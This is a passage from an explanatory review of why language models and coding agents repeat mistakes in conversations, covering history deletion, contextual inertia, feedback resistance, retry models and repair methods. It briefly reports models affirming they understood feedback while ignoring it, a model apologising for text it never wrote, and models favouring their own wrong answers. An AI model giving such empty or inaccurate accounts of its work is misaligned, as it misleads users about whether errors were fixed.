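Keeping the full history gave the worst average results for all three models, possibly because the transcripts were longer. But length probably doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B did four points better when the history was regularly cleared than when only the six most recent rounds were kept, because both methods leave transcripts of about the same average length. Wan and colleagues think clearing works better because it regularly cuts the history to almost nothing, which interrupts a run of imitation. For Llama-3.1-8B, though, the two methods were nearly equal.

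The harness can also replace deleted rounds with a summary written by a model. Qwen3-8B scored 68.8 with these summaries, almost the same as with deletion alone. The researchers infer that summaries help mostly by removing the old replies.

Deleting history hurts performance when the model needs something that was deleted. In ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 with the full history and 54.5 with periodic clearing. Similarly, if the harness deleted the user's complaint along with the failed command, the calendar assistant would no longer have a record of which format the calendar accepts.

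### Tracing wrong answers to earlier replies

Experiments with planted errors show the effects errors can have, but not how many of a model's ordinary failures they cause. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, tried to estimate this by turning single questions, mostly maths problems, into conversations. In some, the user supplied the facts one at a time, and the model replied after each. In others, the user first gave a complete problem containing wrong values, then corrected them one by one. These corrections resemble the user's complaint in an apologize-then-repeat loop, except that the user made the original mistake.

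One example concerns the cost of a man's physical therapy. Over several turns, the user says that he went twice a week for six weeks and that each session lasted two hours. Before learning the price, the model assumes that insurance covers 80% of the cost, which the user never said. The user then gives the price as $125 an hour. The right answer is $3,000, but the model again subtracts the invented insurance and answers $600.

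To find out how common this is, the researchers collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer. They kept only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it received all the facts in one message. GPT-4o then read each conversation and attributed the failure to one of three causes:

- An earlier reply was wrong, and the model carried the error forward.
- The earlier replies seemed correct but misled the model when new facts arrived.
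- The earlier replies were good, and the model made a fresh mistake in its last reply.

The first two causes accounted for 70% to 90% of the failures. Chen and colleagues attribute both to contextual inertia, their name for a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning.

This percentage depends on the judgement of a language model that read the conversations. Nobody removed the misleading reply to check whether the answer would then have been right. The models could usually solve the selected problems from a single message, which is some indirect evidence that the misleading reply caused the errors. But selecting these problems also raises the percentage, because it leaves out problems that the models would often have got wrong with any history.

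The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer followed the reasoning in the previous reply. Most followed it very closely, and right answers did so about as closely as wrong ones. Sticking to earlier reasoning is therefore not always a fault. When that reasoning is sound, reusing it saves the model from starting again.

The models could usually still produce the correct answer, but the conversation made it less likely. On a single attempt, accuracy was on average more than 20% lower when the facts came one at a time than when they came together, and 10% lower when the user corrected wrong values. When the models had eight attempts and one correct answer was enough to count as a success, the declines shrank to less than 7% and about 2%.

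### Whether thinking removes the effect

Sinha and colleagues also gave the running-sum test to Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same at every rate of planted errors, even when all the earlier replies were wrong.

The researchers offer two possible explanations. First, training reasoning models by rewarding right results may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Second, the harness deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. The researchers read some of the thinking and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

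That observation is hard to reconcile with the scoring. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total. A model that ignored its earlier answers and added up all the words again would therefore lose points whenever the last planted total was wrong. The paper doesn't explain how the models avoided this penalty.

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step in its reply did not have the same benefit. Gemma 3 models still became less accurate when their earlier reasoning and totals contained planted errors. When the researchers deleted the earlier reasoning from the transcript, the models stopped reasoning even though they were still instructed to reason, apparently because they copied the format of their previous replies. The researchers also told models to recheck their earlier total at every turn. This helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks soon filled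 the transcript. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited and often made mistakes in the check itself.

Other results suggest that reasoning does not reliably prevent this problem. Chen and colleagues applied their attribution method to OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and GPT-5-mini and again traced more than 70% of failures to earlier replies. That percentage doesn't measure how often the models failed, so reasoning may still have made failures much rarer.

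Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also thinks before it answers, was among the models that did worse on the shape problems in Nam and colleagues' experiments. They limited its thinking to 2,048 tokens, and a longer limit might have helped. The model also imitated its earlier replies when questions had no right or wrong answer. On a set of questions from real users, it gave an average of 49 different responses in 50 attempts, but only 8 when the conversation already contained five copies of one earlier response.

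The evidence that thinking removes self-conditioning therefore comes from one family of open models, on one arithmetic task without corrections. Sinha and colleagues also tested well-known reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but only on how many additions each could do in a single reply, with no earlier errors in the transcript. Their experiments are from 2025, so they don't cover the reasoning models released in 2026.

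### Training models to rely less on earlier replies

Wan et al., Chen et al., and Nam et al. each propose a way to train models to stop this imitation. Wan et al. had a model choose its next action twice in the same situation, once with the full history and once with only the recent rounds. They then trained it to prefer the action it had chosen with less history, without checking which action worked better. The training adjusted only about 0.4% of the model's weights.

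The training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history. The 59.0 is still well below the 68.9 that the untrained model scored with clearing. The training had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 59.2 to 59.8 with clearing and from 48.3 to 47.9 with the full history.

Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One part of their score is whether the final answer is right. The other part is higher if the original model would have been likely to write the same reply after receiving all the facts in one message. For a reply with tokens $m_1, \dots, m_T$ and a message $f$ that contains all the facts, it is:

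$$R_s=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_0\big(m_t \mid f,\, m_1,\dots,m_{t-1}\big)\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability under the model before this training. A reply that subtracts an imaginary insurance payment should score low, since nothing in the full problem makes insurance likely.

In conversations where the user corrected wrong values, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 60.3% to 74.5%. But reinforcement learning that scored only the final answer reached 73.4%, and for Qwen2.5-7B it did slightly better than the full method (83.6% against 82.2%). So most of the improvement in handling corrections came from practising on difficult conversations. The extra term made more difference when the facts arrived one at a time, raising Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on maths problems from 63.6% to 71.5%.

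The training also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after corrections from 86.8% to 94.1% when the model ran with thinking enabled.

Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in the training transcripts and rewarded small models for answering correctly despite them. On test transcripts with planted replies, these models' accuracy was on average 43% higher than that of models trained the same way without planted errors.

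The benefit was much less reliable when the models had to recover from their own mistakes. Nam and colleagues let three models make up to three attempts at each GPQA question, with no feedback in between. Qwen3-4B scored 54.0% both with and without the training. Gemma 2 2B improved from 15.2% to 34.9%, though training without planted errors had already brought it to 26.8%.

A model that learns to disregard an answer planted in the conversation can instead give the answer it would have given on its own. But if the earlier answer was the model's own mistake, disregarding it may lead the model to make the same mistake again.

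## Errors the model produces again without copying them

In re-derivation, a model produces the same error again from the task, without copying its earlier attempt. The weights and the task that led to the first error are the same on the next try, so the error can return even if the transcript doesn't contain it. This is why Gumaan's small model still repeated its failed calls after the harness deleted them.

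If the calendar assistant wrote "March 5" a second time because it copied its first command, the error should become rarer once that command is removed from the transcript. If it instead worked out the date again and made the same mistake, "March 5" should also appear in a new conversation.

A fair test has to keep the correction, though. With only the original request, the assistant would probably write "March 5" again simply because it can't know which format this calendar accepts. A better test puts the complaint's information into the new request. Call the request $q$, the correction $k$, the failed attempt $a$ and the error $e$. The test then compares two probabilities:

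$$p(e\mid q,\,k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(e\mid q,\,a,\,k)$$

Comparing how often the model repeats an error with and without the failed attempt in context, while keeping the correction in both cases, helps show whether the error depends on copying. If the rate is already high without the attempt, the error doesn't depend on a copy. If the rate is high only with the attempt, the attempt brings the error back, most likely through copying. The correction must not quote the error, because the model could copy it from there.

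### When the model lacks what the right answer needs

The calendar user's complaint supplies the missing fact, but some errors come from a gap that such a complaint can't fill. In 2025, many users reported that chatbots gave wrong answers when asked for a seahorse emoji, which did not exist in Unicode, the standard that defines emoji. The chatbots said there was one, wrote a horse or tropical fish emoji, said it was wrong, and tried again, sometimes for many lines.

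Theia Vogel, a programmer who studies language models, analysed this in the blog post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) by checking which tokens the internal state of Llama 3.3 70B was closest to at each layer. The model seemed to build up a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji", much as it does for emoji that exist. But in its last step a model can only choose among the tokens it has, and the closest match was a different emoji. The model could respond to that emoji as a mistake only once it was in the transcript.

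A user who replies "that's a horse" is right but hasn't told the model that no seahorse emoji exists. As long as the model treats the emoji as real, it has no correct token to write, and a new conversation starts from the same false premise. Vogel's analysis and the reports concern models from 2025, and later models may well answer correctly.

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap in knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The test set included 103 reactions that form heterocycles, which are rings that contain at least one atom other than carbon. On these reactions, the model was right at most 1% of the time. When it made nine separate attempts at each reaction, it got at least one right for at most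 1.9% of the reactions.

A stronger model with 27 billion weights, trained on the same explanations, got 42.7% of the heterocycle reactions right. So the smaller model didn't learn these reactions even though the training text contained enough for a better model to learn from. Telling the smaller model that its answer is wrong should rarely help with these reactions, because the right product is almost never among the answers it produces.

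### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

A model might also fail because users explain its mistakes badly. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tried to rule this out by having a second model, GPT-4.1 mini in the main experiments, write the feedback. This model saw the correct answer, every earlier attempt and, for tasks that had one, a full worked solution. They told it to explain what had gone wrong without revealing the answer, and software masked the answer if it appeared anyway.

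The models tested were Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of Llama 4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice science questions and five-digit multiplication. After each wrong answer, the model received the feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. A problem counted as solved once the model had answered it correctly, so accuracy could not fall.

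Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then much more slowly. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback, a ceiling that faulty feedback lowers. On the AIME mathematics problems, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below this ceiling, though the set has only 30 problems, so the gap is about four to eight problems. On the GPQA science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%.

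The explanations helped. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, compared with about 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, the figures were 96.5% and about 86%.

The multiple-choice results are odd because a model could pass these tests by elimination, without understanding the questions. GPQA has four options per question, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. Instead, the models often kept choosing the same one or two options over many rounds.

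In the hardest task, the models had to multiply five-digit numbers in base 16. The feedback showed the intermediate products and hid only the final sum. No model got more than 20% right after ten rounds, although both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at five-digit multiplication in base 10. This looks like re-derivation, since a model that makes mistakes in base-16 arithmetic will make them on each new attempt, whether or not it can see the old ones. However, the errors need not be the same each time, and the feedback was less reliable for this task.

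After the models received feedback, Jiang and colleagues asked them whether they understood it and whether they would update their view of the problem. The models answered yes to each question more than 95% of the time. These answers are close to the acknowledgement in an apologize-then-repeat loop, and were just as uninformative.

### What "resistance" covers

Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to analyze the failed attempts of the two versions of Claude and identify why problems stayed unsolved. Depending on the task and version, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of the failures to "feedback resistance", meaning that Claude had not properly used good feedback. It attributed most of the others to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's classifications on 96% of a sample.

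This label leaves open whether the model ignored the feedback or couldn't act on it. o4-mini's instructions included a separate category for problems beyond the model's knowledge, which would cover many re-derived errors. But the published results have only three groups (resistance, faulty feedback and other), so we can't tell how often o4-mini chose that category.

The researchers also tried to force new answers. Raising the temperature a little in each round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. In a second version, they drew 25 answers per round, threw out any the model had given in an earlier round, and picked at random from the rest. This worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the ceiling on every task.

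On GPQA, this second result means that the model kept giving some of the same wrong answers. Each question has only three wrong options, and the filter let each of them through at most once. If a question was still unsolved after ten rounds, all 25 answers in most rounds must have been either unreadable or wrong answers that had already failed. But the old attempts were still in the transcript, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model copied these answers or worked them out again.

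*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares giving a model feedback with simply telling it to improve its answer. In 2,000 cases where the researchers had deliberately damaged the answer, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger of two models and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. In 1,000 cases that were more natural, it raised the share from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

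So feedback often works, and smaller models need it more. Both models did worse on the natural cases. We should expect this if re-derivation is an obstacle, because a model is less likely to re-derive an error that someone else planted. But the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

### Confidence, familiarity and a model's own answers

One might expect a model to hold on to an answer that it was sure of. How well this holds in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues depends on the measure of confidence. The average probability of the tokens in the first answer predicted whether that answer was right, but not how much feedback would improve it. Another measure, semantic entropy, did predict improvement. The researchers drew 50 answers to the same question, grouped the ones with the same final answer, and estimated the probability $P(C_i)$ of each group:

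$$H=-\sum_i P(C_i)\,\log P(C_i)$$

$H$ is zero if all 50 answers agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. Feedback corrected almost none of the initially wrong answers when $H$ was lowest, and 40% to 80% of them at higher values.

This explains less than it seems to. According to the paper's method description, the 50 samples were drawn with the old answer and the feedback already in the prompt. A low value on a question the model got wrong therefore means that the model kept giving one answer despite the feedback, which nearly restates the resistance the measure is supposed to explain.

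How often a subject appeared in training did not explain the failures. For trivia questions, Jiang and colleagues estimated this frequency from Wikipedia page views and found no consistent link with improvement. The length of the calculation didn't explain the failures either, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit than on five-digit multiplication.

The models also failed on mostly different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models never solved, only two went unsolved by all three. For five-digit multiplication, only one of 141 such problems did. The persistent errors therefore depended on the model as well as the task, as expected if the models were re-deriving their errors. But each model also had its own failed attempts in its transcript, and copying those could produce the same pattern.

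Models may also keep a wrong answer because they rate it too highly. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Wenda Xu and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, assess and revise their own output in translation, writing and mathematics. All six favoured their own output, and the bias grew over repeated rounds of self-correction even as the text became more fluent. Accurate external feedback reduced the bias. If a model judges its own wrong answer to be right, it may leave the answer unchanged after rereading it, whether it copied the answer or derived it again.

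### Changing an answer without repairing it

The chemistry model gave up too many answers, whereas models in the multiple-choice tests kept answers that they should have given up. Aneesh and colleagues trained the chemistry model in three stages, first on explanations written by a larger model, then on its own correct solutions, and last on pairs of its own correct and incorrect solutions. Its accuracy on 5,000 test reactions rose from 31.0% to 38.9% and then to 42.8%. At each stage, the researchers told the model that its answer was incorrect, whether or not it was.

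The table compares this message with other follow-ups and with a completely new attempt. Each range covers the three training stages.

| After the first answer | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| New attempt with no history | 25.1% to 41.8% | 17.2% to 17.7% |
| Neutral request to review the answer | 3.2% to 5.7% | 1.1% to 1.8% |
| Hint that there may be an issue | 7.8% to 11.7% | 2.8% to 3.9% |
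| Statement that the answer is wrong | 21.5% to 32.3% | 6.0% to 6.4% |
| Statement that the answer is right | 1.9% to 2.6% | 0.9% to 1.7% |

When told that it was wrong, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. After the last stage of training, its accuracy was about 32% when it was told it was wrong, compared with 41% after a neutral review.

Changing an answer on request is easy, because any other answer will do. On a yes-or-no question, that is also enough to repair an error. A chemical reaction has a great many conceivable products, and nearly all of them are wrong, so a model that merely switches will rarely land on the right one. To use the correction as evidence, the model has to work out what the correction implies for the other candidates. Even a bare "that's wrong" carries some information. If the model rules out the rejected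 answer $a$ and otherwise keeps its probabilities, the probability of any other answer $b$ becomes:

$$p(b\mid \text{not } a)=\frac{p(b)}{1-p(a)}$$

Suppose the model gives a wrong product a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.2. If it then rules out the wrong product, the probability of the right one rises to 0.4.

When the chemistry model tried again with no history, it corrected about 17% of its wrong answers. Ruling out the rejected product can only raise that figure, so a model that used the complaint only to rule out that product would have corrected at least 17%. With the old answer and the complaint in view, the chemistry model corrected only about 6%.

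Aneesh and colleagues conclude that the model treats criticism as an instruction to change its answer. The numbers fit that conclusion, but a direct test would compare how readily the model gave up wrong answers and right ones. The table doesn't allow this comparison because it leaves out changes from one wrong product to another. The model also wasn't simply obeying, since it kept at least two thirds of its right answers.

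The model did write as if it were reconsidering. In its thinking, it used phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" about four times as often after being told it was wrong as after a neutral review. The researchers suspect that the model never learned when and how to revise, since only 11% of the explanations it was first trained on contained such a phrase. They ran the feedback tests only on this small model, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger general-purpose assistants. The feedback also didn't explain why the answer was wrong.

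### One loop can contain both

The chemistry results also suggest that a model can fail to correct an error either because it copies its old answer or because it derives the same answer again. About 94% of the wrong answers stayed wrong when the transcript contained the old answer and a complaint, and about 83% did when it contained neither. The difference probably comes from the old answer, because the model almost always kept its answer when asked only to review it. Without the old answer, the model had nothing to copy, but some of its wrong answers were new errors, so 83% is an upper limit on how often it derived the same wrong product again.

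These are averages, and in a single conversation the two causes can look alike. One example of resistance in Jiang and colleagues is a multiple-choice question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, or Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and mentioned Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding varieties of it. The feedback was to look for the crop that was "actually the catalyst". In its next reply, the model called Borlaug's wheat a catalyst and chose wheat again.

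One sentence of the second reply, on wheat and Borlaug, is almost word for word the same as in the first. The model may have copied it, but it was answering the same question with the same weights at a temperature of 0, so it might have written the sentence even if the first reply had been removed. Many histories begin the Green Revolution with Borlaug's wheat, so the model's training text probably favours this answer (which is also a reason to doubt the test's answer key). The feedback gave it no fact that pointed to another crop.

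The balance between producing an error anew and copying it can also shift as a loop goes on, as it did in Mahaut and Franzon's experiments. A chatbot could produce its second wrong answer without copying the first, then partly copy its third and fourth from earlier answers.

The transcript alone doesn't show which of these happened, because it records only the chosen tokens, not their probabilities. With an open model, a researcher can compute the probability of the error with and without the failed attempt. With a commercial chatbot, the researcher usually has to estimate both probabilities by running each version many times. If the calendar assistant wrote "March 5" in nine out of ten runs with the failed command in the transcript, and in eight out of ten without it, re-derivation would be enough to explain most of the repeats. One repeat in a single new conversation wouldn't be enough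 to tell which happened.

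## What ends a loop

Some ways of ending a loop act on copying, some on re-derivation, and some on both. The table lists the main ones and the effect each should have, based on the mechanisms described so far.

| Way out | What it changes | Copying | Re-derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean restart | A new transcript without the failed attempt | Removes the text to copy | No effect, unless the new request includes the correction |
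| Deleting the model's replies | The user's messages stay, the model's go | Removes the text to copy | Little effect |
| Repairing the faulty turn | One earlier misreading | Removes that misreading, keeps the rest | Helps if the error followed from the misreading |
| Outside information | Adds a fact or a test result | Has to outweigh the old text | Can supply what the model lacked |
| More varied sampling | Which token the software picks | Sometimes escapes | Helps only if a right answer is already fairly likely |

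### A model of retries

In May 2026, Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, worked out how much an agent would gain from clean restarts if failed attempts made later ones worse. A task has $T$ steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability $e_0$. On later attempts, with a failure in the transcript, each step fails with a higher probability $e_1$. The chances of success on the first attempt and on each later one are therefore:

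$$p_0=(1-e_0)^T \qquad p_1=(1-e_1)^T$$

The agent is out of luck after $K$ attempts only if it fails the first and then all $K-1$ later ones, so:

$$P(\text{success within } K)=1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

If every retry starts clean, $p_0$ applies each time and the result is $1-(1-p_0)^K$.

In a hypothetical ten-step task, the agent makes an error at each step with probability $e_0=0.02$ on the first attempt and $e_1=0.142$ on retries. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.817 and each retry with probability 0.216. The agent succeeds within three attempts with probability 0.89, compared with 0.99 if every retry starts clean. Out of a thousand such tasks, it would leave about 112 unsolved, compared with about 6 with clean retries.

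Yang's conclusion that clearing the transcript before a retry always helps follows directly from the assumption that $e_1$ is larger than $e_0$. If the failed attempt and its correction improve the next attempt, $e_1$ is smaller than $e_0$ and, by the same formula, keeping the transcript is better. Deletion was the wrong choice for Gumaan's small model, which repeated its failed calls most often after the harness deleted them.

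To estimate the size of the effect, Yang used the scores of a coding agent called Verdent on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software problems. Verdent solved 76.1% of the tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If its attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang put the two scores into the formula, assumed eight steps per task, and got an error rate per step of 0.034 on the first attempt and 0.239 on a retry. By this estimate, each step was 7.1 times as likely to fail on a retry.

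Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001, but this doesn't really test the model, because Yang chose the one free value to match the one score. The ratio also depends on the assumed number of steps, rising from about 3.7 with one step to almost 8 with very many. Yang infers from the phrase "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" that Verdent's attempts shared a transcript, but the phrase could also describe separate runs.

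### Hard tasks look like contaminated ones

A bigger problem is that an agent only retries tasks it has failed, and these are harder than average. Suppose that Verdent has a 0.937 probability of solving each of 81.2% of the tasks on every attempt, and can never solve the others. Failing an attempt then doesn't lower its chance of solving the same task on the next one. Yet the agent would solve 76.1% of the tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, which are the reported scores.

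Yang's other data show that task difficulty matters a lot in practice. Two more coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, started every retry from scratch. USEagent went from 33.2% on one attempt to 49.5% within five, whereas independent attempts would have reached 86.7%. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, against a predicted 79.0%. Both shortfalls are about twice Verdent's, and Yang attributes them to differences in difficulty between tasks.

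Fitting Yang's formula to USEagent's scores, again with eight steps, gives an error rate 2.2 times as high on retries, although no failed attempt was present to cause the increase. So the 7.1 figure combines the effect of old attempts, whatever its size, with the effect of hard tasks. Separating the two would require retrying the same failed tasks with and without the old transcript.

### Fresh context without more success

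Jain and Vedam (2026) ran something close to that comparison in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, using four tasks from the same benchmark. Their agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In earlier runs on these tasks, it had often written three tool calls in a row that the harness could not read, and the harness then ended the run.

In the new version, the harness threw away the conversation at that point instead. It restarted the model with the original task and a short automatic summary of which files had changed. The files stayed as the agent had left them. Each version got 20 attempts of at most 60 model calls each.

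| | Ordinary harness | Fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in unreadable calls | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Runs that used up all their calls | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Tasks solved | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Average cost | $0.038 | $0.059 |

The fresh context changed how the runs failed without making them succeed, and they cost 56.7% more. (Some of the change in the first row comes from the design, since the new harness intervened exactly where the ordinary one gave up.)

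This doesn't contradict Yang's model. Yang's formula assumes that clearing the transcript restores the first attempt's chance of success. But any wrong edits survived the reset, and continuing to work from them can keep that chance from recovering. The agent also solved the tasks in only 2 of 60 attempts without a reset. At that success rate, even three clean attempts would produce a success only about 10% of the time, so most runs would have failed with or without the old transcript. With 20 runs per version, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

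The unreadable calls may well have been copies of one another, in which case the fresh context did stop the copying. But the agent still didn't know how to fix the bug.

Jain and Vedam also used recorded attempts at seven tasks to simulate full restarts, which reset the files too. They gave the agent 30 calls in total and compared one long attempt with restarting after 16 calls. For GPT-5.6 Luna, restarting raised the success rate by 2.29 percentage points, but the whole gain came from one failed attempt at one task. For a DeepSeek model, restarting cut the success rate from 68.57% to 26.29%, because many of its successful attempts needed more than 16 calls. The restarts were scheduled rather than triggered by errors, so the results mostly show the harm of discarding work in progress.

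Their arithmetic also explains why spotting a failing attempt isn't enough. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed if left alone, and a monitor flags 90% of the failing ones and 10% of the succeeding ones. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability $p$, restarting every flagged attempt changes the overall success rate by:

$$0.5\times0.9\,p-0.5\times0.1\,(1-p)=0.5\,p-0.05$$

The same monitor produces a gain of 35 points when $p=0.8$ and a loss of 5 points when $p=0$. Similarly, whether a user is likely to gain by giving up on a looping conversation depends on whether the model can do the task at all.

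### Removing the model's own replies

A user could delete only the model's side of the conversation and keep their own instructions and corrections. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using 350 real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. Each conversation had five to ten rounds, on subjects such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the users' messages from the second round on, with either the full transcript or one without the model's earlier replies. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better.

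The table shows how many of the four models gave answers of comparable quality with the reduced transcript. "Comparable" includes small losses, where the margins of error were at most ten percentage points apart.

| What the model saw besides the current message | Comparable quality |
|---|---|
| All user messages, and each reply cut to one sentence | 3 of 4 models |
| Only the exchange just before | 3 of 4 models |
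| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 models |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 models |

So the models could usually do without most of their old text, but not all of it. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages made sense on their own. The old replies in the main test also came from whichever chatbot the user had originally talked to. When the tested models worked from their own earlier replies instead, they often did about as well with placeholders as with the full transcript.

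Huang and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check 729 answers by GPT-5.2 for mistakes caused by an earlier reply, and it flagged 104. The most common type resembles the apologize-then-repeat loop, with the model following its earlier reply despite the user's new instructions. In one conversation, a user who had received code for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data, asked for a different method called t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code that caused a bug, but it wrote correct t-SNE code when the UMAP code was removed from the transcript.

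To test whether long transcripts were the problem, the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated 96 of the flagged answers. The judge flagged none of the new ones. This is good evidence against length as the cause, though slightly weaker than it looks. An answer can hardly carry over an old mistake that is no longer in the transcript, and some flags might have disappeared on a simple rerun.

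In one of these reruns, GPT-5.2 apologized for the unrelated text, none of which it had written, saying that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

Deleting replies also restored some, but not all, of the accuracy that models lose when a maths problem arrives one fact at a time. The remaining loss must have had another cause, such as new mistakes.

Whether deletion helps with a correction depends largely on whether the user's message makes sense on its own. The calendar user's complaint does, because it states the required format. In one of the WildChat conversations, a user who had asked for references wrote that the second one was not working, which can't be understood once the list is deleted. Messages that corrected an error weren't studied separately, so we don't know how much deletion would reduce repeated errors.

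### Repairing the turn where the error began

A restart discards everything the conversation got right, along with the mistake. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, tried to remove only the mistake. Their method, Loci, works from a record of what the assistant concluded from each exchange. When the user rejects the assistant's suggestion, Loci goes through everything the user might have wanted and works out which conclusions would have been wrong in each case. The probability that conclusion $i$ is wrong is the total probability of the options it rules out:

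$$c_i=\sum_x b(x)\,\big[1-\ell_i(x)\big]$$

Here $b(x)$ is the probability that the user wants option $x$, given the rejection, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if conclusion $i$ allows that option and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an assistant has concluded that a user wants to fly before 6 p.m. and wants a direct flight, and the user rejects its suggestion. Suppose also that the user wants a direct evening flight with probability 0.6, a morning flight with a stop with probability 0.3, and an evening flight with a stop with probability 0.1. The conclusion about the time rules out both evening flights, so it scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The conclusion about direct flights rules out both flights with a stop, so it scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Loci deletes a conclusion if its score is high enough, asks the user to confirm it if the score is middling, and otherwise keeps it.

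Most of the tests used Twenty Questions, in which the assistant guesses a hidden item from yes-or-no answers. The table gives the average number of further questions, checks and wrong guesses needed to recover after a failure. The middle column gives the results for a simple method that checks the assistant's conclusions with the user, starting with the latest.

| Task | Restart | Latest first | Loci |
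|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, planted misreadings | 63.8 | 13.8 | 10.0 |
| The same with 200 bird species | 428.4 | 25.8 | 20.5 |
| Twenty Questions, the model's own misreadings | 41.8 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Booking dialogues, planted misreadings | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Restarting was a major setback in Twenty Questions, partly because the assistant could misread answers again. With more possible items, it needs more answers, and it can misread any of them. In the booking dialogues, restarting worked better than the simple checks because the assistant had only a few facts to collect and could ask for each one.

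Morosini and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had made the mistakes, which of its conclusions was most likely wrong. Recovery took 41.1% fewer steps on average with Loci's ranking than with the model's own. Asking a looping chatbot where it went wrong may therefore be a poor way to find the error, at least with a model this small.

Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want, and the tests assumed that users always confirm or reject a conclusion correctly. The calendar user doesn't need it, because they have already said what is wrong. Loci would be more useful to someone who can see only that a result is bad, several turns after the misreading that caused it.

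### Adding outside information

None of these deletions gives the model a fact it didn't have. A small experiment with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash suggests that revision achieves little without new information. The models reviewed and revised their own answers for ten rounds, in 144 runs covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. With no new information, the share of the text that changed per round fell from 19.3% in the early rounds to 8.7% in the late ones. The wording became smoother, but the models often left wrong answers uncorrected.

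In half of the conditions, the third round included one outside check (a calculation, a looked-up fact or the result of running the code). The amount of change then rose by 28%, and the models kept revising in later rounds. The 28% doesn't show how many errors were fixed, because a revision can change an answer without correcting it. All three models are also small and old by 2026 standards, and no user told them they were wrong.

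Anthropic's guide to Claude Code similarly recommends giving the agent a check it can run itself, such as a set of tests. This helps most when the result shows what is wrong. If a test reports only that an attempt failed, a model that can't work out the right answer is little better off, and the failed attempt is still in its context to copy.

Such checks can also cause loops, because the agent keeps trying until it passes. A limit on the number of tries ends the loop without fixing the error. Claude Code can refuse to let the agent stop while a check is failing, but lets it stop after eight refusals in a row. *Best practices for coding with agents* (Robinson, 2026), a guide to the coding tool Cursor, includes a similar script that stops after five rounds.

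### Sampling with more variety

In the earlier made-up example, "March" still had a probability of 0.60 after the complaint. If the software samples three retries, each from that same transcript, at least one will begin with something other than "March" about 78% of the time. That answer may also be wrong, so the user or a program has to check the results.

Sampling can't help much when the right answer is very unlikely. Jain and Vedam's agent used sampling, at a temperature of 0.7, in every attempt at the SymPy tasks it failed (SymPy is a software library for algebra). Experiments by Jiang and colleagues also suggest this, since higher temperatures made answers more varied but hardly more accurate.

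Switching to a different model may also end the loop, since it has different weights and may not make the same error. Robinson recommends giving hard problems to several models at once and picking the best result. This may have rescued the friend in Bhargava's column.

### What developers tell users to do

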